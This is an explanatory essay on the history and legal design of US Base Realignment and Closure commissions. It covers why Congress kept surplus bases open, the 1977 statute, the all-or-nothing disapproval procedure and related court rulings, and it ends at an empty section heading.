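# Base Realignment and Closure commissions and all-or-nothing congressional votes

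## Why Congress kept bases it agreed were unneeded

Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) is the process the United States used to close or realign domestic military bases in five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. Realigning a base means moving units, functions or jobs to or from it, without necessarily closing it. In each round, an independent commission drew up a list of bases to close or realign, and the list took effect unless Congress rejected the entire list. The five rounds affected 424 bases or parts of bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025).

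Congress turned to commissions after the ordinary way of closing bases had failed for a decade. Twight (1989), in *Institutional Underpinnings of Parochialism*, found no major closure between 1977 and 1988, although the Defense Department had recommended hundreds of closures and realignments. Estimates of the possible savings ranged from $2 billion to $5 billion a year. By the late 1980s most members of Congress accepted that some bases had to close, provided the bases were in other members' districts.

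### What a base is worth, and to whom

The largest bases employ tens of thousands of soldiers and civilians and support much of the local economy, but taxpayers across the country pay to run them. The highest estimate of the savings from closing all the surplus bases was $5 billion a year, or about $20 for each of the roughly 245 million Americans of the late 1980s. Closing any one base would usually save each person only cents. Few voters in Oregon will write to a senator about a depot in Texas to save that much, while the people who work at the depot have a strong reason to write repeatedly to keep it open.

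Towns tended to overestimate the harm from closures. A Defense Department study that Twight cites counted 138,138 civilian jobs on former defense sites by 1986, against 93,424 defense jobs lost there. The department had an interest in that finding, and the count covers only places where its redevelopment projects were complete. But Mayer (1999), in *The Limits of Delegation*, reports that later studies by RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research also found much less damage than predicted. These findings were little help to House members, because recovery took years, they faced election every two years, and the conventional wisdom in Congress was that voters who lost their jobs would turn on whoever had failed to protect the base.

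Mayer calls this a collective dilemma, a situation in which each member's sensible choice produces a result that nearly all members consider worse than the alternative. Giving up a surplus base would cost a representative's district the payroll and save it only a small share of the national waste, so the representative fights to keep the base whatever the others do. Because the others reason the same way, the country keeps all of its bases, including those that almost every member would rather close. Vote trading makes matters worse, since a member who helps to close a colleague's base can expect no help later.

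Members acted from duty as well as calculation, since speaking up for the district is part of a representative's job. At a 1973 hearing, Representative Jerome Waldie of California asked how a member from Rhode Island could stop arguing for jobs for his unemployed constituents just because it had been a mistake to put the bases there. But when 435 House members and 100 senators all conscientiously defend their constituents' jobs, Congress will keep almost any base open.

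Congress preserved Fort Douglas, for example. The Army established it at Salt Lake City in 1862 to guard telegraph and stagecoach routes and to watch the Mormon settlers. By the 1980s it had shrunk to one percent of its original size, much of it in the middle of the University of Utah campus, and was known mainly for its pleasant surroundings and nearby ski resorts. The Carter administration tried to close it, but Utah's congressional delegation defeated the attempt, and the fort stayed open until the first BRAC round.

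### Closure by announcement, 1961 to 1976

The dilemma alone does not explain why closures stopped in 1977. Members had the same motives in 1961, when closures were frequent, but the law was different. Robert McNamara, President Kennedy's defense secretary, could close bases more or less by announcing it. He named 73 in 1961, 33 in 1963, 63 in April 1964 and another 95 in November 1964. The affected members protested at hearings, but the department closed the bases anyway. Twight cites John Lynch's count of 954 realignment actions announced between 1960 and 1969, all but two of which the department carried out.

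Some members of Congress had influence at an earlier stage, over which bases the department named for closure. The political scientist Douglas Arnold studied the Army's and Air Force's base decisions from 1952 to 1974. According to Twight, he found that installations not represented on the congressional military committees were more than twice as likely to close as those that were, even after he controlled for base size. Selection may explain part of the gap, since members whose bases matter most to the services may be the ones who seek seats on those committees. Even so, the finding makes it hard to believe that military planners chose on merit alone and that Congress interfered only afterwards.

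Congress could also save a particular facility by passing a law about it, as it did for the Naval Academy's dairy farm. The Navy had founded the farm in 1911, after contaminated milk gave midshipmen typhoid. By the 1960s commercial dairies could supply safe milk for less. Congress's auditors estimated that closing the farm would save $83,803 a year, and in 1965 the Navy planned to close it. In 1967 Congress passed a law forbidding the closure. Charles Mathias, a Maryland congressman, objected to treating the 600 cows at Gambrills as sacred, but he too wanted federal jobs on the land and hoped another federal use would bring more of them. The ban lasted until 1998, by which time the Navy thought it could save $260,000 a year by buying its milk.

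Passing a special statute to protect each threatened base was laborious. After the November 1964 closure list, released two weeks after a presidential election, Congress looked for a general form of protection. In 1965 it passed a bill that would have delayed every closure for 120 days after a report to Congress, and allowed such reports only between January and April. President Lyndon Johnson vetoed it. The Miller Center's *He Ought to Be Removed* (2022) transcribes a conversation two days later in which Johnson complained to the Speaker of the House that the clause had come from "the crazy committee over there". He meant the House Armed Services Committee under L. Mendel Rivers of South Carolina, whom he mocked in connection with the Charleston Navy Yard. Johnson also claimed that no senator he had spoken to knew what was in the bill.

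Johnson publicly objected on constitutional grounds. In *Statement by the President Upon Signing the Military Construction Authorization Act*, Johnson (1965) called the waiting period "repugnant to the Constitution" but accepted a milder version. For bases with more than 250 personnel, the Defense Department had to justify a closure to the armed services committees and then wait 30 days. The rule covered only 16 of the 127 installations affected by the department's next package, announced that December. More lists followed, including 280 actions in October 1969, 341 in March 1970 and 274 in April 1973.

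In March 1976 the department proposed to cut Loring Air Force Base, in northern Maine, by 83 percent. Maine's delegation, led by Senator Edmund Muskie, became a main force behind a much stronger bill. Under its section 612, as described in the White House staff file *H.R. 12384* (1976), the department would have had to name a base as a candidate for closure, spend at least nine months on an environmental evaluation, send Congress its final decision with a detailed justification, and wait another ninety days. President Gerald Ford's legal counsel recommended signing the bill, partly in the hope that a fixed procedure might "depoliticize" closures. Most of Ford's other advisers wanted a veto.

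President Ford vetoed the Military Construction Authorization Act, which would have delayed base closures. The White House's *Veto of the Military Construction Authorization Act* (1976) estimated that the delay would cost up to $150 million in the next year's budget and keep some 11,300 unneeded military and civilian positions. Congress had already removed the civilian positions from that year's defense bill, and an administration paper in the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library called voting to keep the bases where those civilians worked "clearly an inconsistent action". The House voted 270 to 131 to override the veto, but the Senate's 51 to 42 vote fell short of the required two-thirds.

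### How the 1977 statute stopped closures

Within three months Congress sent Ford a second bill. His adviser James Cannon told him in a memorandum, *H.R. 14846* (1976), that it matched the first except for four changes to the closure section. The new bill dropped the fixed nine-month period and cut the final wait from ninety days to sixty. Before that wait, the department only had to comply with the National Environmental Policy Act, the 1969 law that makes federal agencies study the environmental effects of their major decisions. Budget officials estimated that the new bill would add about two months to existing practice. Ford signed it on September 30, 1976, calling it a "substantial compromise" on Congress's part.

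Congress made the rule permanent in 1977, as section 2687 of title 10 of the U.S. Code. It covered bases with at least 500 authorized civilian posts, and the amendment notes in the U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* show that Congress lowered the figure to 300 a year later. It also covered any realignment that cut a base's civilian posts by more than 1,000 or by more than half. A president could waive the procedure by certifying a military emergency or a national security need. Otherwise a closure had to get through the following steps:

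1. **Notice that the base was a candidate.** The department had to give this before it reached a decision, so the town and its delegation had months to organize. Senator George McGovern had warned in 1976 that the delay would only give chambers of commerce time to come to Washington and lobby.

2. **The environmental study.** Opponents could go to court over whether the study was adequate. Local lawsuits delayed the closure of Rickenbacker Air Force Base in Ohio by six years, and the Army had to prepare five separate impact statements to bring its basic helicopter training together in one place.

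3. **The detailed justification.** This had to cover fiscal, local economic, budgetary, environmental, strategic and operational consequences, and each of these gave a hostile hearing something to dispute.

4. **The sixty-day wait.** Congress could use it to write a ban on the closure into a bill already on its way to passage.

5. **The money.** Section 2687 did not create this obstacle, but it came at the end of the same road. Closing a base costs money at first, because the units that leave need buildings somewhere else. The department had to ask Congress for those funds base by base, and Congress could refuse.

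The law gave Congress no formal vote on closures, and the negotiators who settled the text of the 1976 bill had stressed that the decisions belonged to the Defense Department. Lawrence Korb, the assistant secretary of defense who dealt with bases in the early 1980s, still described the law as "the functional equivalent of giving Congress a veto". The department had to complete every step before it could close a base, so the base's defenders could keep it open by blocking any one of them.

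Ford's officials made the mistake of focusing on the waiting period. They had estimated that the whole existing procedure, including environmental work, took six to nine months. Twight thinks the environmental requirement alone would take at least a year, so that shortening the vetoed bill's waiting period was meaningless. The Defense Department saw some of the danger and asked Ford to declare on signing that the section gave private parties no right to sue, but the White House left this out of his statement.

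President Carter's defense secretary, Harold Brown, tried the new procedure with 85 proposals in April 1978 and 157 in March 1979. None led to a major closure or realignment, and the department sent Congress no new package until 1985. This may have been partly because the defense budget was growing fast in the early 1980s, which made savings less urgent. But Korb's testimony suggests the main reason was that members of Congress deterred the department from trying. He recalled at least ten occasions when a member heard about a planned change, even a minor one, and telephoned to say that his vote depended on dropping it. He told Congress in 1985 that over the previous ten years the department had studied 24 of the 601 major bases in the continental United States as prime candidates for closure and had closed eight. Most of the other sixteen survived because of congressional action or the threat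 of it. The eight closures seem to conflict with the usual statement that no major base closed after 1977, but Korb's ten years began around 1975, so they may have been decided before the statute took effect.

A reprieve could also become permanent. In 1979 the Air Force finalized its decision to cut Loring. Maine's members of Congress threatened a law to forbid the cut, then won large construction budgets for the base over the department's objections. By 1985 Korb conceded that closing Loring no longer made sense because so much had been built there.

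### The failed repair of 1985

By the mid-1980s the deficit was at a record, and some members of Congress had grown uncomfortable with the role the law gave them. When Barry Goldwater took over the Senate Armed Services Committee, he was startled to learn that a 1977 statute had nearly ended base closures, according to the Center for American Progress. In November 1985 Congress rewrote section 2687. The Defense Department could now announce a final decision without first naming candidates, but it then had to wait 30 legislative days or 60 calendar days, whichever was longer.

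The rewrite also required the department to submit closures with its annual budget request, which undid much of the rewrite's benefit. Proposals now arrived just as Congress was writing the yearly defense bill, which was so large and necessary that presidents could hardly veto it over a single base. Senator Phil Gramm of Texas had proposed a $1 billion annual fund for closures in general, so that members would approve the money without knowing whose base it would close. Congress removed the fund before passing the reform.

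The services tested the new procedure with one base each in the budget for fiscal year 1988. The Air Force offered Mather Air Force Base in California, and Congress immediately barred the department from spending money even to study closing it. The Army offered its Materials Technology Laboratory at Watertown, Massachusetts, then withdrew the proposal, citing inaccurate data. An unnamed Defense Department official told Twight by telephone that the real reason was pressure from senior Massachusetts legislators. Twight's account rests on that one source, but it fits what Korb had described under oath two years earlier. The full Congress did not debate whether the military needed either site.

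### Why Congress would not trust the Pentagon

Congress could have repealed the 1977 statute and gone back to McNamara's way of closing bases, but members had reasons to refuse beyond protecting their own districts. Senator Dale Bumpers of Arkansas told the Senate in 1985 that the law existed to stop presidents and defense secretaries from punishing members who disagreed with them, and Senator Carl Levin of Michigan said that the executive had used closures as a club. Speaker Sam Rayburn is said to have advised new members not to seek a base, because any member who had one was at the department's mercy. A 1995 course essay by Richardson, a lieutenant colonel, retells a story that Lyndon Johnson closed Amarillo Air Force Base because Texas members would not vote with him on the debt limit. The story may have been exaggerated, but members did not need to be sure it was true to be wary.

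The department's conduct also gave members of Congress reason to distrust its closure decisions. In early January 1961 an Army general assured Representative Peter Frelinghuysen of New Jersey that there were no plans to discontinue Raritan Arsenal. The Army had finished its survey of the arsenal the previous July, and it decided to close it the next month. When Representative Margaret Heckler of Massachusetts asked for the case studies behind the 1973 closures, the Navy called them internal documents, and the Air Force replied that its own had been "partially destroyed". The Air Force cited efficiency both when it moved its communications command from Scott Air Force Base in Illinois to Richards-Gebaur in Missouri in 1970 and when it decided four years later to move the command back.

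The promised savings were also open to doubt. In 1988 Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci gave Congress the example of a move that cost $240 million and saved $40 million a year, paying for itself in six years. But he also said that savings normally began only after the move, in about the fifth year. Twight discounted the figures at 10 percent a year, because a dollar saved later is worth less than a dollar spent now. Six years of savings starting in the sixth year were then worth about $109 million, and recovering the full $240 million took over 48 years. Spreading the initial costs over the first five years reduced the recovery period to just under 20 years. A lower discount rate would shorten it further, but no reasonable assumption would bring it back to six.

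Members of Congress most feared that the Pentagon would choose bases for partisan reasons, and two lists reinforced that fear. In 1985 Representative Patricia Schroeder, a Colorado Democrat, complained that the Pentagon's lists seemed to be based more on politics than on military usefulness. The following year Congress asked Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger to suggest budget cuts, and he offered to close three bases: one in Schroeder's district, one in that of the Democratic Speaker, Tip O'Neill, and one in that of William Gray, another leading Democrat. In 1990, after the first BRAC round, Defense Secretary Richard Cheney issued a list of 55 closures and realignments without using a commission. Democrats charged that 98 percent of the job losses fell in their districts. Because they held the majority in Congress, an impartial list would also have put more of the losses in their districts,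 but almost certainly a smaller share than that.

Arnold's figures come from the years when the Defense Department had the most freedom to choose which bases to close, and even then its choices favored bases with supporters on the relevant committees. Restoring that freedom would have restarted closures without making the selection any less political, and Mayer concludes that Congress would never have agreed to it. In 1987 Representative Dick Armey, a Texas Republican, proposed having a commission choose the bases instead, and Congress passed a version of his bill in October 1988.

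## How a closure list took effect without a vote of approval

Under the new law, a closure list took effect unless someone with authority stopped it. Congress was the last body with that authority, and it could stop a list only by passing a law against it before a deadline.

A closure list could take effect only if the defense secretary, in the first round, or the president, in later ones, approved it in writing, but Congress did not have to approve it. The 1990 law, reprinted with its amendments as *Base Closure Statute*, even defined the "date of approval" of a closure as the date on which Congress's power to disapprove it expired. Many descriptions of BRAC blur this difference between Congress and the executive branch, including two that correctly treat each list as a single package. *Chapter 4* (1995), a history of the earlier rounds in the 1995 commission's report, credits Congress with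 the "same accept or reject in full option" as the defense secretary. Justice David Souter wrote in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dalton v. Specter* (1994) that the president and Congress "must accept or reject" each list as a whole.

If Congress did not act, the BRAC laws required the secretary of defense to close every base on the list. Under the 1977 statute, inaction by Congress had at most left the Defense Department free to close a base.

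### The 1988 Act

Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci set up a commission by charter in May 1988. That October, Congress gave the commission's work legal force by passing the *Defense Authorization Amendments and Base Closure and Realignment Act* (1988). The commission's 12 members, whom Carlucci appointed, had to review every military installation in the United States and send him a list of recommended closures and realignments by December 31. He could carry out any of them only if he told the armed services committees by January 16, 1989, that he approved all of them and that the department would carry them all out.

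The commission reported on December 29, and Carlucci accepted the whole list in January. Congress then had 45 days from March 1, not counting long recesses, to enact a joint resolution of disapproval. Like a bill, a joint resolution must pass both houses and then goes to the president to sign or veto. The 45 days ran out in May without Congress enacting a resolution of disapproval.

For bases on the list, the 1988 Act removed most of the obstacles that had kept bases open since 1977. Opponents could otherwise have used those obstacles to block closures even though the list took effect by default. The secretary could ignore section 2687 and any clause in a spending or authorization act that restricted money for closing bases. The National Environmental Policy Act no longer applied to the choice of bases. It still applied to how the department closed a base and moved its units, but the department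 did not have to reconsider whether to close the base or whether another would do instead. Anyone suing over these matters had to file within 60 days.

The Act also created a single Base Closure Account. Congress still had to fund the account but no longer had to approve the cost of each closure separately. Senator Gramm had failed to get a general fund of this kind in 1985.

### The 1990 Act, step by step

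The 1988 Act covered only one list. In November 1990, after the quarrel over Cheney's list, Congress passed the Defense Base Closure and Realignment Act, which provided for rounds in 1991, 1993 and 1995. Congress later amended it to add the 2005 round. Until April 2006, the Act's process was the only way to close a base big enough to fall under section 2687, except in a military emergency or for national security. The department could not even spend money to announce outside the process that such a base was under consideration, a rule that would have prevented Cheney from issuing his 1990 list.

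Each round went through six steps. The dates here are those for 1991.

1. The secretary sent Congress a force-structure plan, which set out the likely threats over the next six years, the units needed to meet them and the money likely to be available. The plan could not refer, even indirectly, to any base that might close. The secretary also published draft criteria for choosing bases, took public comments for at least 30 days and issued the final criteria by February 15. The criteria had default force of their own, since they stood unless Congress enacted a resolution against them by March 15.

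2. By April 15 the secretary could send the commission a list based on the plan and the criteria, with a justification for each base. He had to consider all bases equally, whether or not the department had tried to close them before. Senior officials who supplied information had to certify that it was accurate and complete to the best of their knowledge.

3. The commission held public hearings on the list while Congress's auditors examined the secretary's reasoning. It could change an item only if it found that the secretary had "deviated substantially" from the plan and the criteria. To add a base, it also had to publish a notice 45 days before it reported and hold hearings on the addition. Its report was due on July 1.

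4. The president had until July 15 to approve or disapprove the commission's recommendations. If he objected to any part of the list, he had to send back his reasons, and the commission then had until August 15 to produce a revised list. He could do this only once. If he had not approved either version by September 1, the round ended and no bases closed.

5. When the president sent the approved list to Congress, a 45-day clock started. It skipped any day on which either house was away on a recess of more than three days, and it ended early if Congress adjourned for the session. Only a joint resolution of disapproval enacted within that time could stop the list.

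6. The department had to begin every closure and realignment within two years of the day the president sent the list, and finish them all within six.

Through the first four steps, inaction mostly kept bases open. The president could cancel the 1993 or 1995 round by failing to nominate commissioners, the secretary could decline to send a list, and the president could let September 1 pass. From the fifth step on, the listed bases would close unless Congress acted to prevent it, and Congress had spent the previous decade keeping bases open by delay.

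### The 2005 calendar

Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld announced the first preparations for the 2005 round on November 15, 2002, according to *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood 2005). The Defense Department issued its selection criteria in February 2004 and sent Congress the required report on March 23, according to its *BRAC 2005* page. That report had to include a 20-year force-structure plan, rather than a six-year one, and an inventory of American bases worldwide.

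| Deadline | Required step | Result of inaction |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2004, with the budget request | The secretary certifies that more closures are needed and will bring each military department net savings by fiscal year 2011 | The round ends |
| March 15, 2005 | The president nominates commissioners | The round ends |
| May 16, 2005 | The secretary publishes his list | The commission has nothing to review |
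| September 8, 2005 | The commission reports to the president | The president has nothing to approve |
| September 23, 2005 | The president approves the list or objects to it | The round ends unless he approves by November 7 |
| October 20, 2005 | The commission revises the list, if the president objected | The president has no revised list to approve |
| November 7, 2005 | The president sends Congress his approval of the first or the revised list | The round ends |
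| 45 days after the president sends the list | Congress enacts a resolution of disapproval | **The list takes effect** |

Rumsfeld published his list on May 13, 2005. President George W. Bush approved the commission's version on September 15, so the commission never had to revise it. Two House members introduced resolutions of disapproval on September 20, and the House rejected one of them on October 27. No senator introduced one. Congress had 45 days to disapprove the list, and that period, lengthened by a recess, ended in early November. The implementation deadlines counted from September 15, so the Defense Department had until September 15, 2007, to begin the closures and realignments and until the same date in 2011 to finish them.

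### What section 2908 prevented

Section 2908 of the 1990 Act set a "fast track" procedure for resolutions of disapproval, and most of its rules protected people who wanted to stop the closures. The list would take effect unless Congress disapproved it within 45 days. Without these rules, a committee chairman who supported the closures could have blocked a resolution by never scheduling it, and a few senators could have talked until the 45 days were over.

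The Congressional Research Service's *"Fast Track" Legislative Procedures Governing Congressional Consideration of a Defense Base Closure* (2015) sets out the rules. Any member of either house could introduce a resolution within ten days of Congress receiving the list. The resolution went to the armed services committee, and if the committee had not reported it by the twentieth day, it moved automatically to the chamber's calendar. From the third day after that, any member who had given a day's notice could move to take the resolution up. The chamber voted on this motion without debate, and if it failed, a member could offer it again.

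Once a chamber took up the resolution, it could do nothing else until it had voted. Debate lasted at most two hours, down from ten in the 1988 Act. If one chamber passed its resolution first, the other had to take its final vote on that resolution, so the two never had to reconcile different versions.

Other parts of section 2908 also protected the list. The law prescribed the resolution's title and text, leaving only the date blank, and barred floor amendments, so a member could not turn a vote on the whole list into a vote on one base. Opponents also had to organize quickly because they had only ten days to introduce a resolution.

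The guarantee of a vote on a resolution disapproving the list was easier to remove than the rule that the list took effect by default. The Constitution lets each house set its own rules, and section 2908 expressly preserved that power, so either house could change the voting procedure without the agreement of the other house or the president. In 1989 Representative Les Aspin obtained unanimous consent to postpone the motion to take up the resolution until April 18. In 1993 the Senate cut its debate to one hour. The House went further in September 2005, when it voted to let only the majority leader, or someone the leader chose, make the motion. The majority leader could then have prevented a vote, though the House did vote four weeks later. Opponents of the list could remove the default only by changing the law.

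Members introduced ten resolutions of disapproval over the five rounds. One resolution in each round reached a final vote and failed, in the Senate in 1993 and in the House in the other four years. Since a resolution that failed in one house could not become law, the other house had no need to vote. The House never voted on the 1993 list, which closed bases in many members' districts.

### The blocking threshold

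A resolution of disapproval could become law if simple majorities of both houses passed it and the president signed it, or if two-thirds of each house voted to override his veto. From 1991 on, the president would have approved the same list a few weeks before receiving the resolution, so the Congressional Research Service considered a veto likely. In practice, stopping a list therefore required two-thirds of each house.

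Overriding a veto of the disapproval resolution took a two-thirds vote in each chamber, or 290 representatives and 67 senators if every member voted. The list therefore took effect if 146 representatives or 34 senators voted to sustain the veto. Absences lowered these numbers because the two-thirds rule applies only to members who vote. In October 2005, 409 representatives voted for or against the resolution, and at that turnout a House override would have taken 273 votes.

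An ordinary bill to approve the same list would have reversed the burden.

| | Votes in Congress needed to close the bases | Votes needed to keep them open |
|---|---|---|
| Bill approving the list | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate, or 60 if opponents filibuster | 218 in the House, or 51 in the Senate, or 41 in the Senate to sustain a filibuster |
| BRAC list, president in favor | None, unless opponents force an override vote | 290 in the House and 67 in the Senate |
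| BRAC list, president willing to sign a disapproval | None, unless opponents force a vote | 218 in the House and 51 in the Senate |

Suppose 60 percent of each house, or 261 representatives and 60 senators, opposed a list that the president supported. A bill to approve the list would fail in both houses, but under BRAC the list would take effect.

The threshold was harder to reach because opponents had to complete any override within the 45 days. The Constitution gives a president ten days, not counting Sundays, to return a measure to Congress (FindLaw, *Article I, Section 7*). Section 2908 provided no fast procedure for a vetoed resolution, so each house would have considered it under its regular rules. Opponents would have needed to pass their resolution through both houses about two weeks before the deadline.

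All five lists would have survived even without this threshold, if a simple majority in one house had been enough to reject them, because no resolution of disapproval ever won more than about a fifth of the votes cast. Members may have voted differently because they knew the resolution would fail, but that should have made protest votes more common, since a member could vote to save a local base without endangering the round. The small number of such votes suggests that most members were willing to let the lists go through.

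Letting the list take effect by default probably mattered mainly because it protected closures from delay. A bill of approval would have had to get through committees and both floors, and members with threatened bases had shown between 1977 and 1988 that they could use those stages to stall closures without a majority. Under BRAC, delay no longer kept a base open, so members needed a majority to block the list, and most likely two-thirds to override a veto.

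### Why one house could not reject a list

Congress could not have made a list easier to reject by letting one house reject it alone. It had used that device, the legislative veto, in many earlier laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* defines it broadly as a provision that lets Congress, or part of it, override an executive action without passing further legislation. A one-house veto over base closures would have let 218 representatives or 51 senators block every closure on a list, regardless of the president's position.

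The Supreme Court struck down the legislative veto in *INS v. Chadha* (1983), five years before the first BRAC law. Jagdish Rai Chadha had stayed in the United States after his student visa expired. In 1974 an immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that it would cause him extreme hardship. Immigration law let either house of Congress veto such a suspension. In December 1975 the House did so for Chadha and five others, without debate or a recorded vote, on a resolution that members had not seen in print.

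The Court held that the House had in effect legislated. Its resolution changed the legal rights and duties of people outside Congress, including Chadha and the attorney general, and without the veto provision only a new law could have done that. The Constitution requires legislation to pass both houses and go to the president, so the House could not do this alone. The same reasoning rules out a veto by both houses that does not go to the president. A vote to reject a closure list would likewise have changed the defense secretary's legal duties. Congress therefore had to use a joint resolution, which the president could veto, and overriding that veto would take two-thirds of each house.

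*Chadha* also contains a passage that seems to threaten BRAC itself. Justice Byron White, in dissent, compared suspending a deportation to proposing legislation, which Congress approved by not vetoing it. The majority replied that Congress could not "in effect enact Executive proposals into law by mere silence". A closure list that took effect because Congress stayed silent looks much like what the majority described.

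A closure list got its legal force from the 1988 and 1990 Acts, which both houses had passed and presidents had signed. Those Acts already ordered the secretary to close whatever bases the process selected, and Congress's later silence left that order in effect. The *Chadha* majority accepted that officials may act under powers a statute gives them without a new vote each time, so long as they stay within the statute.

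Federal employees argued that Congress gave away too much power in the 1988 Act. The federal appeals court in Washington rejected that argument in 1990, according to Watson (2005), in *The Availability of Judicial Review Regarding Military Base Closures and Realignments*. As of 2005, no federal appeals court had found either Act unconstitutional.

After *Chadha*, Congress could lawfully let a proposal take effect only if a law approved it, or let it take effect unless a law disapproved it, and the choice mattered a great deal. Presidents had long been able to reorganize executive agencies by submitting plans that took effect unless one house objected. As the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* recounts, Congress replaced that rule with one requiring both houses to approve each plan within a fixed time. The Reagan administration apparently found the new procedure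 so burdensome that it did not ask Congress to renew the power when it expired. For base closures, Congress instead let the list take effect unless a law disapproved it.

### Trade agreements and agency rules

"Fast track" is also the name for the procedure Congress created for trade agreements in 1974. The president submits a bill to carry out an agreement, members cannot amend it, and each house must vote by a deadline. The procedure resembles section 2908 but has the opposite default, since the agreement takes effect only if both houses pass the bill. In April 2008 the House suspended the timetable for a trade agreement with Colombia, and Congress did not approve the agreement until October 2011. If the House had suspended the section 2908 timetable in the same way, the bases would still have closed on schedule.

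The Congressional Review Act of 1996 is much closer to BRAC. Under that law, a federal agency's new regulation takes effect unless Congress enacts a joint resolution of disapproval. A president who supports the regulation can veto the resolution, which forces opponents to win two-thirds of each house. But Congress considers each regulation separately and can cancel one already in force. The agency also needs no independent commission, since it issues regulations under powers it already has.

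Most of the disapprovals that have become law under the Congressional Review Act came soon after the White House changed parties, when a new president was glad to sign the repeal of a predecessor's late regulations. Congress needs a two-thirds vote to disapprove only if the president vetoes the resolution. BRAC's 45-day limit usually ensured that the president would support the list, because the president who had approved it was still in office when the period ended. The 1988 round was the exception because Carlucci accepted the list in the last days of the Reagan administration and the 45 days began under George H. W. Bush, who had not formally approved it.

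### Why the courts stayed out

Opponents of the 1991 list went to court, as opponents of earlier closures had done. Two days before the president sent the list to Congress, Senator Arlen Specter of Pennsylvania, shipyard workers, unions and other plaintiffs sued over the proposed closure of the Philadelphia Naval Shipyard. They claimed that the commission had used improper criteria, held closed meetings with the Navy and kept some information out of the public record until the hearings were over. Specter also introduced a resolution of disapproval, which the Senate shelved the following February.

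An appeals court was willing to hear some of the procedural claims, but the Supreme Court reversed it in *Dalton v. Specter* in May 1994, with all nine justices agreeing on the result. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote for the majority that federal law generally allows courts to review only an agency's final action. The secretary's and the commission's reports were not final, because no base closed until the president approved the list. The president's approval was final, but the president is not an agency. The plaintiffs also had not shown that he violated the Constitution, since they claimed only that he had accepted recommendations made in breach of a statute. The 1990 Act left the decision entirely to his judgment, and nothing in it stopped him from approving a list with procedural flaws.

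Souter, joined by three other justices, reached the same result based on the design of the Act. He thought Congress had wanted action on a list to be "quick and final", or not to happen at all. The deadlines left no room for years of litigation, and the commission would have disbanded before a court could send anything back to it. He also pointed out that members of Congress had accepted each closure as part of a package, so a court that removed one base would undo the political settlement on all the others.

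Justice Harry Blackmun thought a court could still hear a prompt claim that a commission meeting should be open to the public, or a claim that the president had added a base to the list himself. Watson doubted that hearing the first claim was consistent with the majority opinion, and concluded that courts would probably let a round proceed even if the department, the commission or the president had broken the Act's rules.

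The president and Congress therefore had to do most of the enforcing of those rules, but they could not correct a mistake about a single base on their own. The president could send his objections to the commission once, but he could not make it fix the error. After he had approved the list, Congress could undo an unfair decision about one shipyard under the Act only by rejecting every closure in the round.

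## Why no one could amend the list

Congress had to accept or reject each closure list as a whole, without adding or removing items. This rule also bound the executive branch. According to Twight, Congress applied it to the defense secretary because it feared he would otherwise use closures to pressure uncooperative members. As Mayer notes in a Cato Institute article, President Clinton could have struck Kelly and McClellan, two large Air Force bases, from the 1995 list only by rejecting the entire list.

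### The package rule and the default

The rule that Congress must vote on the list as a whole is separate from the rule that the list takes effect unless Congress rejects it, and Congress has used each without the other. Under the Trade Act of 1974, Congress votes on a trade agreement as a whole, but the agreement takes effect only if Congress approves it. Under the Congressional Review Act, regulations take effect unless Congress rejects them, but it must reject them one at a time.

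In the 1960s, each of McNamara's base closures went ahead unless Congress passed a law to protect that base. Congress rarely did so, which shows that a default can close many bases without an all-or-nothing package. But this default left the choice of bases to the Pentagon, and Congress responded by changing the law. A default with a guaranteed fast vote on each base would probably have closed fewer, because any member with a threatened base could have forced a vote on it alone, and a president might have signed a resolution sparing one base to please an important state.

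If the list had not taken effect by default, Congress would have had to pass a bill approving all of it. Committees tried to write that requirement into Armey's bill in 1988. In the Los Angeles Times' *The House*, Representative John Kasich of Ohio warned that having to take positive action would make closing bases "infinitely more difficult". Most members would probably have voted for a list that spared their own districts, but defenders of the listed bases could have delayed the vote. The package rule dealt only with bargaining over individual bases, so the default was needed to deal with such delays.

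### Why 434 votes could not close one base

Suppose a base costs taxpayers $100 million a year and is worth $60 million a year to the district around it. Closing it would leave the country $40 million a year better off. If the 435 House districts share the cost equally, each would save about $230,000 a year, or about 40 cents per resident at the 1990 population. The host district would lose $59.8 million a year after its share of the savings. If members voted on these figures alone, the closure would pass by 434 to 1.

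Fort Dix in New Jersey shows how differently Congress behaved before the commissions. In 1971 the Army began studying whether to move recruit training out of the fort, and in 1979 the Defense Department decided to do it. New Jersey's members fought the decision at four hearings and demanded an audit. The auditors found that the move would cost $72.5 million once and save about $15.8 million a year, or roughly $36,000 per House district. The delegation then got a demand for special impact statements into the conference report on the next military construction bill, and later won money for buildings the Army had not requested. Fort Dix was still training recruits when the 1988 commission put it on its list.

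In the example, the 434 winners each gain too little from the closure to fight for it, while the host's representative will fight hard to keep the base and can also trade votes, or logroll. The representative needs the votes of 217 other members, each of whom gives up $0.23 million for the home district, or $49.9 million in all. The base is worth $59.8 million to the host, so its representative could in principle repay all 217 by supporting their projects and still come out about $10 million ahead. The other 217 districts pay their share and get nothing. Because a bare majority bears only about half of a base's cost, logrolling can save any base that is worth more than that to its host, even if the country would be better off without it.

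Members with bases of their own had another reason to help. If sparing a colleague's base lowered the chance of losing a similar one at home by one percentage point, the favor was worth $0.6 million, more than twice what it cost. Arnold found that the safest bases belonged to members of the armed services committees. These members also wrote the bills that could put such favors into law. In 1971 Congress barred the department from disposing of any land at Camp Pendleton in California without new legislation. In 1986 it required 180 days' notice before the department could move the military prison at Fort Riley, Kansas.

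Political scientists call the resulting habit universalism. Members protect a project for everyone who wants one, instead of letting a bare majority take everything. Barry Weingast explained it in 1979 as insurance, since no member knows whether the next majority will include him. His argument assumed that the projects were worth more than they cost, but this base is worth less. If every district had one, keeping them all would leave each district $40 million a year worse off than closing them all. In 1981 Weingast, Kenneth Shepsle and Christopher Johnsen extended the analysis to wasteful projects. They argued that politicians count money spent in their districts as a benefit, even where an economist would count it as a cost. A member who gets credit for the base's whole $100 million budget, and no blame for the taxes, will want to keep the base.

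### Closing 33 bases at once

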